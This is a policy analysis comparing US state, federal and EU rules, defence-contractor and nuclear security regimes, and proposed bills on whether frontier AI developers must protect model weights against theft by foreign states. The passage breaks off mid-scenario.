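In December 2025, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in response to SB 53. The framework describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from AI sabotage and loss of control. It also describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, which could go beyond the law or differ from it.

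California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic's promise to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections is in its separate voluntary policy, so the Attorney General probably can't penalise the company for breaking it unless the compliance framework contains a similar promise. The law's ban on misleading statements is broader and could cover what Anthropic writes about catastrophic risk in either document.

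A company may be more willing to set itself ambitious goals if missing one doesn't break the law, so having two documents is not necessarily evasive. OpenAI also wrote a separate framework for regulators. But to find out which attackers Anthropic is legally required to stop, a reader has to start with the compliance framework, not the better-known policy. SB 53 doesn't prevent Anthropic from excluding the same attackers from that framework as it did from ASL-3.

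### New York followed California, and Illinois added audits

New York's legislature originally chose a standard closer to SB 1047's. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, required reasonable cybersecurity protections that would reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred this version to SB 53 because requiring reasonable protections would allow action against a company that failed to protect the public.

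Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

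Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two state laws, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a control described in a published document exists in practice, which reviewers such as SaferAI can't do. But an auditor who only compares a company's defences with its own framework has no reason to test them against state attackers if the framework excludes such attackers. The audits would be more useful here if auditors also had to judge whether the choice of attackers was reasonable.

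### A state steals the weights

Suppose a developer's public framework promises to stop only non-state attackers. The developer has more than $500 million in revenue. It hosts its best model on its own servers, and the model is above every law's computing threshold. In February 2027, a foreign intelligence service copies the model's weights. The developer discovers the theft ten days later, and nobody has yet been hurt.

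| Law | Did the developer break a duty? | Must it report the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if it signed the code | Possibly, depending on the method and on whether it should have expected states | Yes, within five days of finding out |
| EU, if it did not sign | Only if its protection was not "adequate" | Unclear until serious harm follows |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably, if it made no reasonable effort against states | Yes, within 72 hours |
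| California, SB 53 | No, if it followed its framework | Only if the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably as in California | Probably as in California, but within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |

The thief's method matters a great deal in the EU. If the spies used a phishing email that a criminal gang could also have sent, the developer can't excuse the theft by saying they worked for a government, because its defences were supposed to stop that technique. One successful theft doesn't prove that the defences were inadequate, since even good security sometimes fails, but it gives the Commission a strong reason to ask for test results.

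If the service recruited an engineer, the theft falls under the code's definition of insider threats. A signatory whose Security Goal left out state-recruited insiders would have broken the code before the theft. If the service attacked from outside with a new chain of zero-days, the case depends on whether the developer should have expected a state to want this model. If the model can find zero-days itself, the developer would have a weak argument that it had no reason to expect this.

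Under SB 53, the spies' method matters only if it shows that the developer's practice differed from its framework. The developer isn't liable if the spies got past every control it had described. If they succeeded because staff had switched off one of those controls, it could owe up to $1 million. Its claim to stop non-state attackers could also be misleading if the spies needed only a simple phishing email, unless the developer made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

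The laws differ even more on reporting. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of weights by any "unauthorised actor". The deadline applies when a model's "involvement" led to the breach, which is awkward wording for theft because a stolen model needn't have done anything. But the code explicitly lists the theft of weights, so the deadline is very likely meant to cover it. The developer then has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

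In California, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. If a spy agency stole a model and quietly used it to speed up its own research, the developer might never have to report the theft. Even if the stolen model was later used to help plan a fatal attack, the developer might not be able to connect the death to the theft. SB 1047 avoided this problem by counting the theft itself as an incident.

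Other US rules might require a developer to disclose the theft. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyberattack to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to someone buying or selling shares. The theft of the weights of a developer's best model would probably be material. A privately owned developer has no such duty, so it could have to report the theft to the EU within five days without having to report it to the US state where it happened.

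## Rules for defence contractors and nuclear plants

Two older sets of US rules specify whether a private company must defend itself against foreign states, which the AI laws largely leave open. Some military suppliers must defend against state hackers even when the information they hold isn't secret, but owners of nuclear power plants don't have to defend against an enemy government, because the armed forces are supposed to do that.

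### What military suppliers must protect, and from whom

A US defence contractor's duties depend on what information it holds. The lowest tier covers "federal contract information", meaning unpublished information that a company receives or creates under a government contract. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, requires 15 basic safeguards for it, such as limiting access to authorised users. These safeguards don't specify any attacker.

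The next tier covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of an aircraft part. Contractors protect it under SP 800-171, a list of requirements from the US standards agency NIST. The Pentagon uses a version with 110 requirements, including multifactor authentication and encryption. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, makes the list binding and requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. They must do so even if no one has been hurt, whereas an AI developer in California can wait to see whether anyone is.

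The third tier is the first to address attacks by states. NIST published SP 800-172 in 2021 to protect unclassified information connected to a critical programme or high-value asset, specifically against advanced persistent threats. It adds 35 requirements to the 110. NIST assumed that such attackers would sometimes get in, so the requirements are meant to limit the damage and help the company recover as well as keep intruders out. They include actively searching for intruders, using decoys, and having a second person approve critical operations. A contractor has to follow them only if its contract requires it.

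Classified work has separate rules, written with foreign intelligence services in mind:

- **People:** Staff need a security clearance, normally open only to US citizens, and a reason to see the particular information.
- **Facilities:** The company needs a facility clearance, and it can store and process secrets only in approved places and on approved systems.
- **Ownership:** A company under foreign ownership, control or influence has to limit that influence. In serious cases, it must hand control of its classified business to US citizens whom the government has approved.
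- **Insiders:** The company must run an insider-threat programme and report suspicious contacts, and a government agency inspects it.

All of these would be awkward for an AI developer. Many of the industry's technical staff aren't US citizens, and several frontier developers have raised money from Gulf sovereign funds. A developer also can't decide on its own to have its weights classified, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it.

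### How well the rules have worked

For years, contractors mostly graded their own compliance with SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. These self-assessments could be very inaccurate. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104, but the following year an outside consultant put it at −142. The company didn't correct its score until June 2023, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. One case doesn't show how common such errors were.

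State hackers have also targeted the less protected tiers. The Washington Post reported in June 2018 that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data from a US Navy contractor early that year, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. The data was highly sensitive, but the contractor kept it on an unclassified network. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to guard the main copy of the weights closely but leave another copy on a research server.

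The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' claims. It has three levels:

| Level | Requirements | Who was to check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year | In force |
| 2 | The 110 in SP 800-171 | Usually an independent assessor, every three years | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | Level 2 plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years | Suspended |

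Even Level 3 leaves out 11 of the 35 requirements aimed at advanced persistent threats. One of those 11 is that a second person must approve critical operations, which Anthropic made part of its ASL-3 protections for model weights.

CMMC began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. Under the original timetable, described in GovDataHosting's *The Self-Assessment Grace Period Is Ending*, independent assessments would have started in November 2026, Level 3 in November 2027 and full use in November 2028. But the Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, officials also told contracting staff to remove independent Level 2 assessments and Level 3 from new solicitations and existing contracts. Level 3, the only level designed for state attackers, is on hold, but the Pentagon can still carry out some assessments itself, and contractors still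 have to follow SP 800-171.

### What compliance costs

The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) attributes the changes to "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, and a shortage of assessors. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion.

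*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) put the number of assessors at around 100 and reported that experts thought the programme needed thousands. GovDataHosting, which sells compliance services, estimates that about 80,000 firms need Level 2. If nearly all of them needed an independent assessment every three years, each assessor would have to complete more than one assessment every working day.

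When the Pentagon wrote the CMMC rule, it estimated that a Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. That excluded the cost of the controls, which contractors were already required to have. For Level 3, it estimated that a larger company would spend about $21 million to set up the extra controls and $4 million a year to run them.

That is a lot for a maker of aircraft parts but not for a frontier developer. The set-up cost is about a quarter of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. Securing an AI data centre to SL4 would surely cost much more, because SP 800-172 doesn't cover problems such as keeping weights encrypted while thousands of chips use them. Still, CMMC was suspended mainly because of small firms and a shortage of assessors, and those reasons matter little for an AI rule that would apply to perhaps a dozen rich companies. The difficulty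 would be finding assessors skilled enough to judge defences against an intelligence service.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had another objection. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes her as saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment only checks a contractor at one point in time. She wants continuous checks that keep pace with the threat. This is a good argument against relying on a certificate that lasts three years, but it doesn't support going back to self-assessment. When independent assessors asked her how anyone would prove that contractors follow the rules, she acknowledged that the department still had to resolve this.

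More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's review favoured the pause and some reform. Most contractors would save money from a pause, so the responses are weak evidence of how it would affect security. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and also has an obvious interest, defended its market-based approach as "the converse of bureaucracy". According to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), the task force reviewing the programme had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

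### The attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defeat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) itself defines the attackers that nuclear plants must defend against, in a "design basis threat". The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may have an insider's help, and can attack in several groups at once. The threat also includes a hostile insider acting alone, vehicle bombs on land or water, and a cyberattack.

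The NRC gives plants details such as the number of attackers but keeps them from the public. AI developers could similarly publish the class of attacker they plan for and give the specifics only to a regulator.

Since 2005, the law has also required the NRC to test each plant's defences with a mock attack at least once every three years. A trained team tries to reach and disable vital equipment. The details may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules, including those on security. No regulator tests frontier developers in a comparable way.

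### Why plants needn't defend against an enemy state

The exemption for enemy states is older. In the 1960s, Florida Power & Light applied to build reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami, and a local resident, Paul Siegel, objected that they could easily be attacked from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, refused to consider his objection. In 1967 it adopted a general rule, 10 CFR 50.13, that exempts plants from providing special protection against "attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage" by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

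The commission gave three main reasons. It was not practical to design a reactor to withstand the full range of modern weapons. Defence against foreign enemies was the job of the armed forces and security agencies. And a licensing hearing was a poor place to predict whether another country would attack a particular plant, since any answer would be speculative and might depend on military secrets. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule. It found no sign in the Atomic Energy Act that Congress wanted plant owners to defend against enemy attack.

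An AI developer could make similar arguments about foreign intelligence services, and companies do argue that defending against states is the government's job. But the nuclear rule is a weaker precedent for this position than it looks.

The rule covers attacks and destructive acts, and doesn't mention theft. In *Siegel*, the court thought Congress's concern for national security included preventing the loss or diversion of nuclear material, and keeping both material and secrets from disloyal people. The NRC has a separate design basis threat for the theft of weapons-usable material, which a few private sites hold. Stealing model weights is much more like stealing that material than like bombing a reactor. The closest AI equivalent to an attack on Turkey Point would be a missile strike on a data centre, which nobody expects a developer to stop.

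A foreign government's involvement in an attack doesn't automatically excuse a plant from defending against it either. The 1967 exemption depends on who the attacker is, but when the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2007, it explained that the rule defines a range of attacks and capabilities, not the attackers' identity, sponsor or nationality. A small squad of foreign commandos with rifles could therefore fall within the threat, while a much larger force would not, whoever sent it. A developer that excludes every targeted state operation, even one that a criminal gang could have carried out, excludes more than the NRC does.

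### Who deals with the attacks that plants can't stop

Critics of the 2007 rule wanted the design basis threat to include air attacks, such as one using a hijacked airliner. The NRC refused, arguing that a private guard force can't reasonably be expected to stop an aircraft and that the military and other federal bodies already worked to prevent such attacks. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a federal appeals court in California upheld this decision.

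After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required nuclear plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, including ways to keep the fuel cool after losing much of the site. Plant owners can leave stopping an airliner to the military, but they have to limit the damage if one hits. This approach applies only partly to AI, because once a thief has the weights, the developer can't do anything equivalent to cooling the fuel.

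Courts have also disagreed about whether regulators can ignore attacks that owners don't have to stop. In 2006 the same California court ruled that the NRC could not categorically refuse to consider terrorism in an environmental review of a storage site for used nuclear fuel. Another appeals court disagreed three years later. An AI rule could likewise require a developer to estimate the harm from theft by a state, even if the developer didn't have to prevent it.

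The larger problem for AI developers is that nobody has clearly taken responsibility for the remaining attacks. An air force can see an approaching bomber, and the threat of retaliation discourages whoever might send it. Intelligence agencies, however, routinely steal secrets without starting a war, and no military unit blocks foreign hackers from a company's servers. Government agencies may warn a developer or investigate afterwards, but this gives much less protection than air defence gives against bombers.

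### How AI developers compare

| | Defence contractor | Nuclear plant | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns what needs protecting? | Often the government | The plant's owner | The developer |
| Who pays? | The contractor, which can often recover costs through its prices | The owner, and often its customers | The developer |
| Does the state share intelligence? | Yes, most fully for classified work | Yes, through the NRC and security agencies | Increasingly, but with no settled system |
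| Can the company isolate it? | Often | Largely, behind fences and on separate control networks | With difficulty, if customers use the model |
| What happens after a theft or attack? | The secret is lost, perhaps unnoticed | The damage is usually obvious | The weights are lost, perhaps unnoticed |

The two regimes differ largely because of ownership. The government can set demanding terms for a contractor because it pays for the work and often owns the secrets. An AI developer owns its weights and sells mostly to other customers, which makes it more like a power company. A power company still needs a licence, because an accident can hurt people who never bought its electricity. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, because a stolen model could help a state attack hospitals. Private ownership is a reason for the government to set requirements by law instead of by contract, but it doesn't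 justify weaker requirements.

Intelligence sharing is improving. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June the president told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. But a contractor with cleared staff can still receive a classified warning more easily than a developer whose security team mostly lacks clearances.

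Isolation is the hardest part for an AI developer to copy. A contractor can keep controlled information in a small, separate part of its network, which GovDataHosting claims reduces the systems the contractor has to secure by 40 to 60 per cent. As with SL5, an AI developer could do this much more easily for a model it uses only internally than for one that serves customers.

### Extending defence rules to AI suppliers

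U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it buys. The Pentagon must then make suppliers follow the framework by changing its procurement rules or taking similar action. The section became law on 18 December 2025.

The section covers theft, tampering, supply chains and insider threats. It gives priority to "the most highly capable" systems that may most interest attackers. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, which are the government networks used for intelligence, military command and classified work. The government has to protect these networks from foreign intelligence services, so a framework that left such services out would be hard to reconcile with the text. But the section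 doesn't name states as attackers or require a supplier to stop every state operation.

Its definitions are also broad. They cover any AI system the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components", including model weights, source code, training data and details of the algorithms, as well as any supplier that develops, hosts or stores these. The requirements could therefore reach the copy of the weights on a developer's own servers, not just the one it delivers to the military. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed in May 2026 to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Strong protection on those networks achieves little if a spy can steal the same weights from the company.

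The section has two weaknesses. First, it requires the Pentagon to weigh security against how much it would slow AI development, and a January 2026 strategy memo from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, included the line "speed wins". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), who cite the memo in *The NDAA*, expect that Congress will have to push for a serious analysis of the risks. Second, Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a status update by 16 June 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). The framework must also build on existing programmes as far as feasible, including CMMC, which the Pentagon partly suspended less than seven months after the section became law. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon had not published a framework by early December.

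U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the Pentagon to set a department-wide security policy for AI within 180 days and to report on threats and defences by 31 August 2026. The section mainly concerns the Pentagon's own systems.

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill covering suppliers with AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, these companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. The Pentagon would learn much more about suppliers' defences, but the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so suppliers would not have to stop any particular attacker.

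A company can also avoid procurement rules by not selling to the government, whereas it can't avoid nuclear licensing that way. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Mondaq reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit the government's use of their products. Once a developer loses its contracts for that reason, the Pentagon can no longer use Section 1513 to set its security requirements, however much a foreign state wants to steal its models. Even if a company remains a supplier, the section probably doesn't cover a model it has never sold to the Pentagon, such as one it uses only to automate its own research.

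## Proposals to require security against state attackers by law

A duty covering every frontier model would need a broader law than the Pentagon's procurement rules. Two federal measures under President Biden were partial steps toward such a duty, but the Trump administration withdrew both in 2025. Congress now has three serious bills on frontier AI. They focus more on what models might do than on who might steal them, but each could give a regulator some power over security.

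### Two federal measures that lapsed in 2025

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to say how they protected training runs against "sophisticated threats", who held the weights, and what physical and cyber security protected the weights.

"Sophisticated threats" presumably included foreign governments, but the phrase applied to training runs, where the main danger is tampering. The clause on weights didn't name any attacker. The order only required developers to report on their security, so a developer could have complied by admitting that it couldn't stop a foreign intelligence service. The government would at least have learned which companies had the weakest security. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

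The Commerce Department had issued the second measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a week earlier, and it was aimed at states. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models abroad, and the department would normally have refused one for China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Companies based in the United States or 18 close allies could have stored weights in most other countries without an individual licence if they met security conditions, which were meant to stop foreign adversaries from obtaining the weights from overseas data centres.

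But the rule covered exports and left security within the United States to the companies. Its conditions would not have applied to a developer that kept its only copy of a model in Oregon, even though spies can break into a data centre there too.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that faced limits on buying chips, not to securing weights.

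The government can still use export controls on models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular product needs an export licence. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models, and Mills describes it as the first direct use of export controls on model weights. The department could attach security conditions to such a licence. However, a licence mainly controls whom a developer gives its model to, so requiring one does not by itself prevent theft.

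### The FRONTIER Act: a framework with room for a stronger rule

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill in committee.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties would fall on "large" developers, those that over the previous three years had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". California's law has nearly the same clause but adds "by internal or external parties".

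Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The requirements would have to address every item on the list, including the security of weights. The Under Secretary could perhaps require each framework to name the attackers it covers, or to cover operations up to OC4. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

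Licensed "independent verification organisations" would also assess whether the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, had taken adequate precautions. The text defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a poor test of security, because a model that promised enormous medical benefits might pass with weak protection, even if stronger protection would cost little and leave the benefits intact.

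The definition of catastrophic risk is also poorly suited to theft. It covers the "storage" of a model, so a developer might have to count the danger that someone steals the weights and uses them in a cyberattack. But the harm has to come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A government that used a stolen model to speed up its own AI research might not cause such an incident for years.

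The July text's reporting rules are much stronger than those in California's SB 53, because unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident by itself. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. If a spy agency quietly stole the weights and the developer noticed, the developer would therefore have to tell the government.

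Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as having no binding federal safety standards. That makes a binding rule about attackers less likely.

### MONITOR and SAFE: approval and government standards

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues compare this to the Trump administration's current practice, which the bill would put into law.

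Requiring approval before release comes late for protecting a model's weights, because a spy can steal them on the day training ends. A developer that uses its best model only for its own research may never apply to release it. A regulator could solve part of this problem by examining a developer's security whenever the developer applied to release any model, but a developer with nothing to release would still not be examined.

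The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), so states could require more.

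If those standards covered theft, this would be the most promising of the three bills for defence against states. Resident evaluators could see whether a second person really approves each copy of the weights, and the government could set the class of attacker to defend against without waiting for a developer to choose one. But Hashim and colleagues don't mention any such requirement in their comparison of the bills.

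They criticise the SAFE draft mainly for its timing. Its emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, those measures would not apply until June 2028. All three proposals will have to start again in January 2027, because bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress begins.

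### Amodei's outline and the thief who doesn't wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation for frontier developers that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

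None of these measures requires developers to stop state attackers, but the waiting period makes such a requirement more important. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March and can't use it for AI research until 30 May, a government that steals it on 2 March can start using it for research almost 90 days before the developer can. The SAFE draft has the same problem, because it would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. A law that slows developers down without protecting their weights could therefore help states that steal those weights catch up.

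Requiring developers to include theft by states in their risk assessments could close this gap. Anthropic already recommends roughly SL4 to the whole industry for automated research, so Amodei could consistently ask Congress to require it. The company's earlier lobbying gives some reason to doubt that he will. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in October, separate from Amodei's outline, was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

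### Plans that name states or set levels

The proposals that refer most clearly to state attackers mostly wouldn't bind developers. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill of June 2025, would have the National Security Agency write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft by states and other highly resourced attackers, but developers wouldn't have to follow it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for data centres that can resist the most capable states, but only for the government's own military and intelligence work. Nevo's proposed sprint towards SL5 wouldn't require developers to use its results either.

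*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something closer to a duty. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence and intelligence agencies would sort models into hazard levels within six months and specify the safeguards for each level, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance. Because a hazard level describes only how much harm a model could do, the agencies would also have to decide which thieves the safeguards must stop. Otherwise, a company could protect a model at the highest level with defences designed to stop criminals but not states.

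| Proposal | Applies to | What would set the level of security | Timing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Models above 10^26 operations from large developers | The developer's framework, subject to minimum rules | Rules after 180 days, frameworks after a year | Auditors the developer hires; licensed organisations for the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Conditions for approval | Before each release | Independent verification organisations |
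| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models, including those used internally | Government standards | Mostly after 18 months | Government evaluators |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers | Risk assessments | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Outside testers and resident evaluators |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Models sorted by hazard | Safeguards for each hazard level | Levels within six months | Independent examiners |
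| Nevo's sprint | Nobody by law | RAND's SL5 | Two to three years | US intelligence agencies and Cyber Command |

Under the three bills, developers would pay for their own defences unless Congress adds money. Under the July FRONTIER text, they would also hire their auditors, though neither developer nor auditor could have a financial interest in the other. In Nevo's plan, by contrast, the government would own the secure data centres.

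Helping developers with intelligence is cheaper and has support from both parties. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bill that would let AI companies and security researchers share information about threats, mainly distillation by foreign adversaries, and coordinate their responses. The bill includes safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. It would let a developer warn its rivals if it spotted a foreign intelligence service approaching its engineers, but wouldn't require it to improve its own security.

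### Five ways to write the duty

Congress could put a fixed level into law, such as SL4 for any model that can automate AI research. Companies would know years ahead what they had to build, and officials would not have to bargain with them. Smaller developers would find it hardest to pay. If SL4 cost $1 billion (an invented figure), it would take a tenth of three years' AI spending for a company just inside the FRONTIER Act's top category, and all of it for a company just inside the lower category. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a spy could instead steal the same model from a less well-defended developer. Public funding or shared secure facilities would be better.

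A fixed level also goes out of date. In December 2026 the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. A law that prescribed a particular kind of encryption could have left developers complying with a standard that no longer protected them. The law could instead set the goal of stopping OC4 operations and let an agency update the measures.

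A second possibility is for the government to describe the attacker, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for power plants. The intelligence agencies know far more than any company about how foreign services work, and every developer would have to plan for the same opponent. But if the description is secret, the public can't tell whether officials chose a realistic attacker or one that the industry could easily stop. The regulator could publish the class of attacker and whether each company passed its tests, and congressional committees could check the rest. The public description would need to be detailed enough for engineers without clearances to work from.

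Under a duty to justify, the developer chooses which attackers to defend against and defends that choice to a regulator. The EU's code comes closest to this approach. The approach suits AI because different models can attract quite different thieves, but a developer saves money by choosing weak attackers. Congress could correct for that by requiring developers to defend against state attackers unless they show, for each model, that states would gain little from theft or tampering. The regulator would need the power to reject bad arguments and staff who could recognise them.

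Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice says in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the auditing and data-sharing rules could endanger trade secrets. This is a serious concern for security plans, because an office that held every developer's plans would be a valuable target for the state attackers they are meant to stop. Regulators could reduce the risk by reading the plans on the companies' premises and taking no copies.

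Liability after a theft would avoid much of this paperwork, because a developer would choose its own defences and pay if they failed. The SAFE draft has a liability regime, but Hashim and colleagues describe it as covering unintended actions by a developer's models. If a thief orders a stolen model to attack a hospital, the thief intends the attack, so victims might struggle to use that provision. A general duty of care might serve them better. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted one for AI companies in September, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

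State thefts often stay hidden, which weakens the incentive that liability creates. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of harm to other people, and strong security would cut the chance of it from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The security prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying for $1 billion. But if victims can trace only one theft in four back to the developer, the developer expects to save just $375 million in damages and won't buy it. The developer also has a reason not to look too hard for intruders. Courts could multiply damages by four to account for undetected thefts, but many companies couldn't pay $40 billion. Lower damages for developers that report thefts promptly would help with detection. Liability therefore looks more useful as an addition to a security standard than as a replacement for one.

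Lastly, the government could build and run secure facilities and require developers to keep their most dangerous models there. The government could afford full protection more easily than anyone else, and a developer could move into a government facility faster than it could build its own. But the government could then copy a model, or threaten to shut out a company that refused to let the military use its model as officials wished. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes this a practical concern. To reduce these risks, developers could keep the decryption keys and rely on confidential computing once it is ready, and the law could require a court to approve any government access.

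Testing can create a smaller version of the same problem. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require testing by the Department of Energy. Developers would have to give the department their models' weights on request. Each copy the government held would need protection as good as the developer's own.

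All five designs have to deal with open-weight models, since guarding weights against China makes little sense if the developer then publishes them. The FRONTIER Act's security clause covers only "nonpublic" weights, which keeps the law from banning open models but could let a developer avoid the cost of security by publishing. The July text partly guards against this by treating the release of weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment.

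A law that also required a licence to publish weights would probably face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that once weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints, so they offer only limited help. A duty to protect unpublished weights is much easier to defend, because it addresses theft without restricting what a developer may publish.

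### One developer under two of the designs

Suppose a developer has spent $12 billion on AI over three years and forecasts in January that its next model will be able to do the work of its research staff by July. Two rivals are building similar models. The numbers and dates are invented.

**The government specifies the attacker.** Two years earlier, the regulator published a requirement that such a model withstand an OC4 operation with help from one recruited employee. The developer has therefore already built most of the defences, at its own expense. It can't use the model for research until those defences withstand a mock attack.

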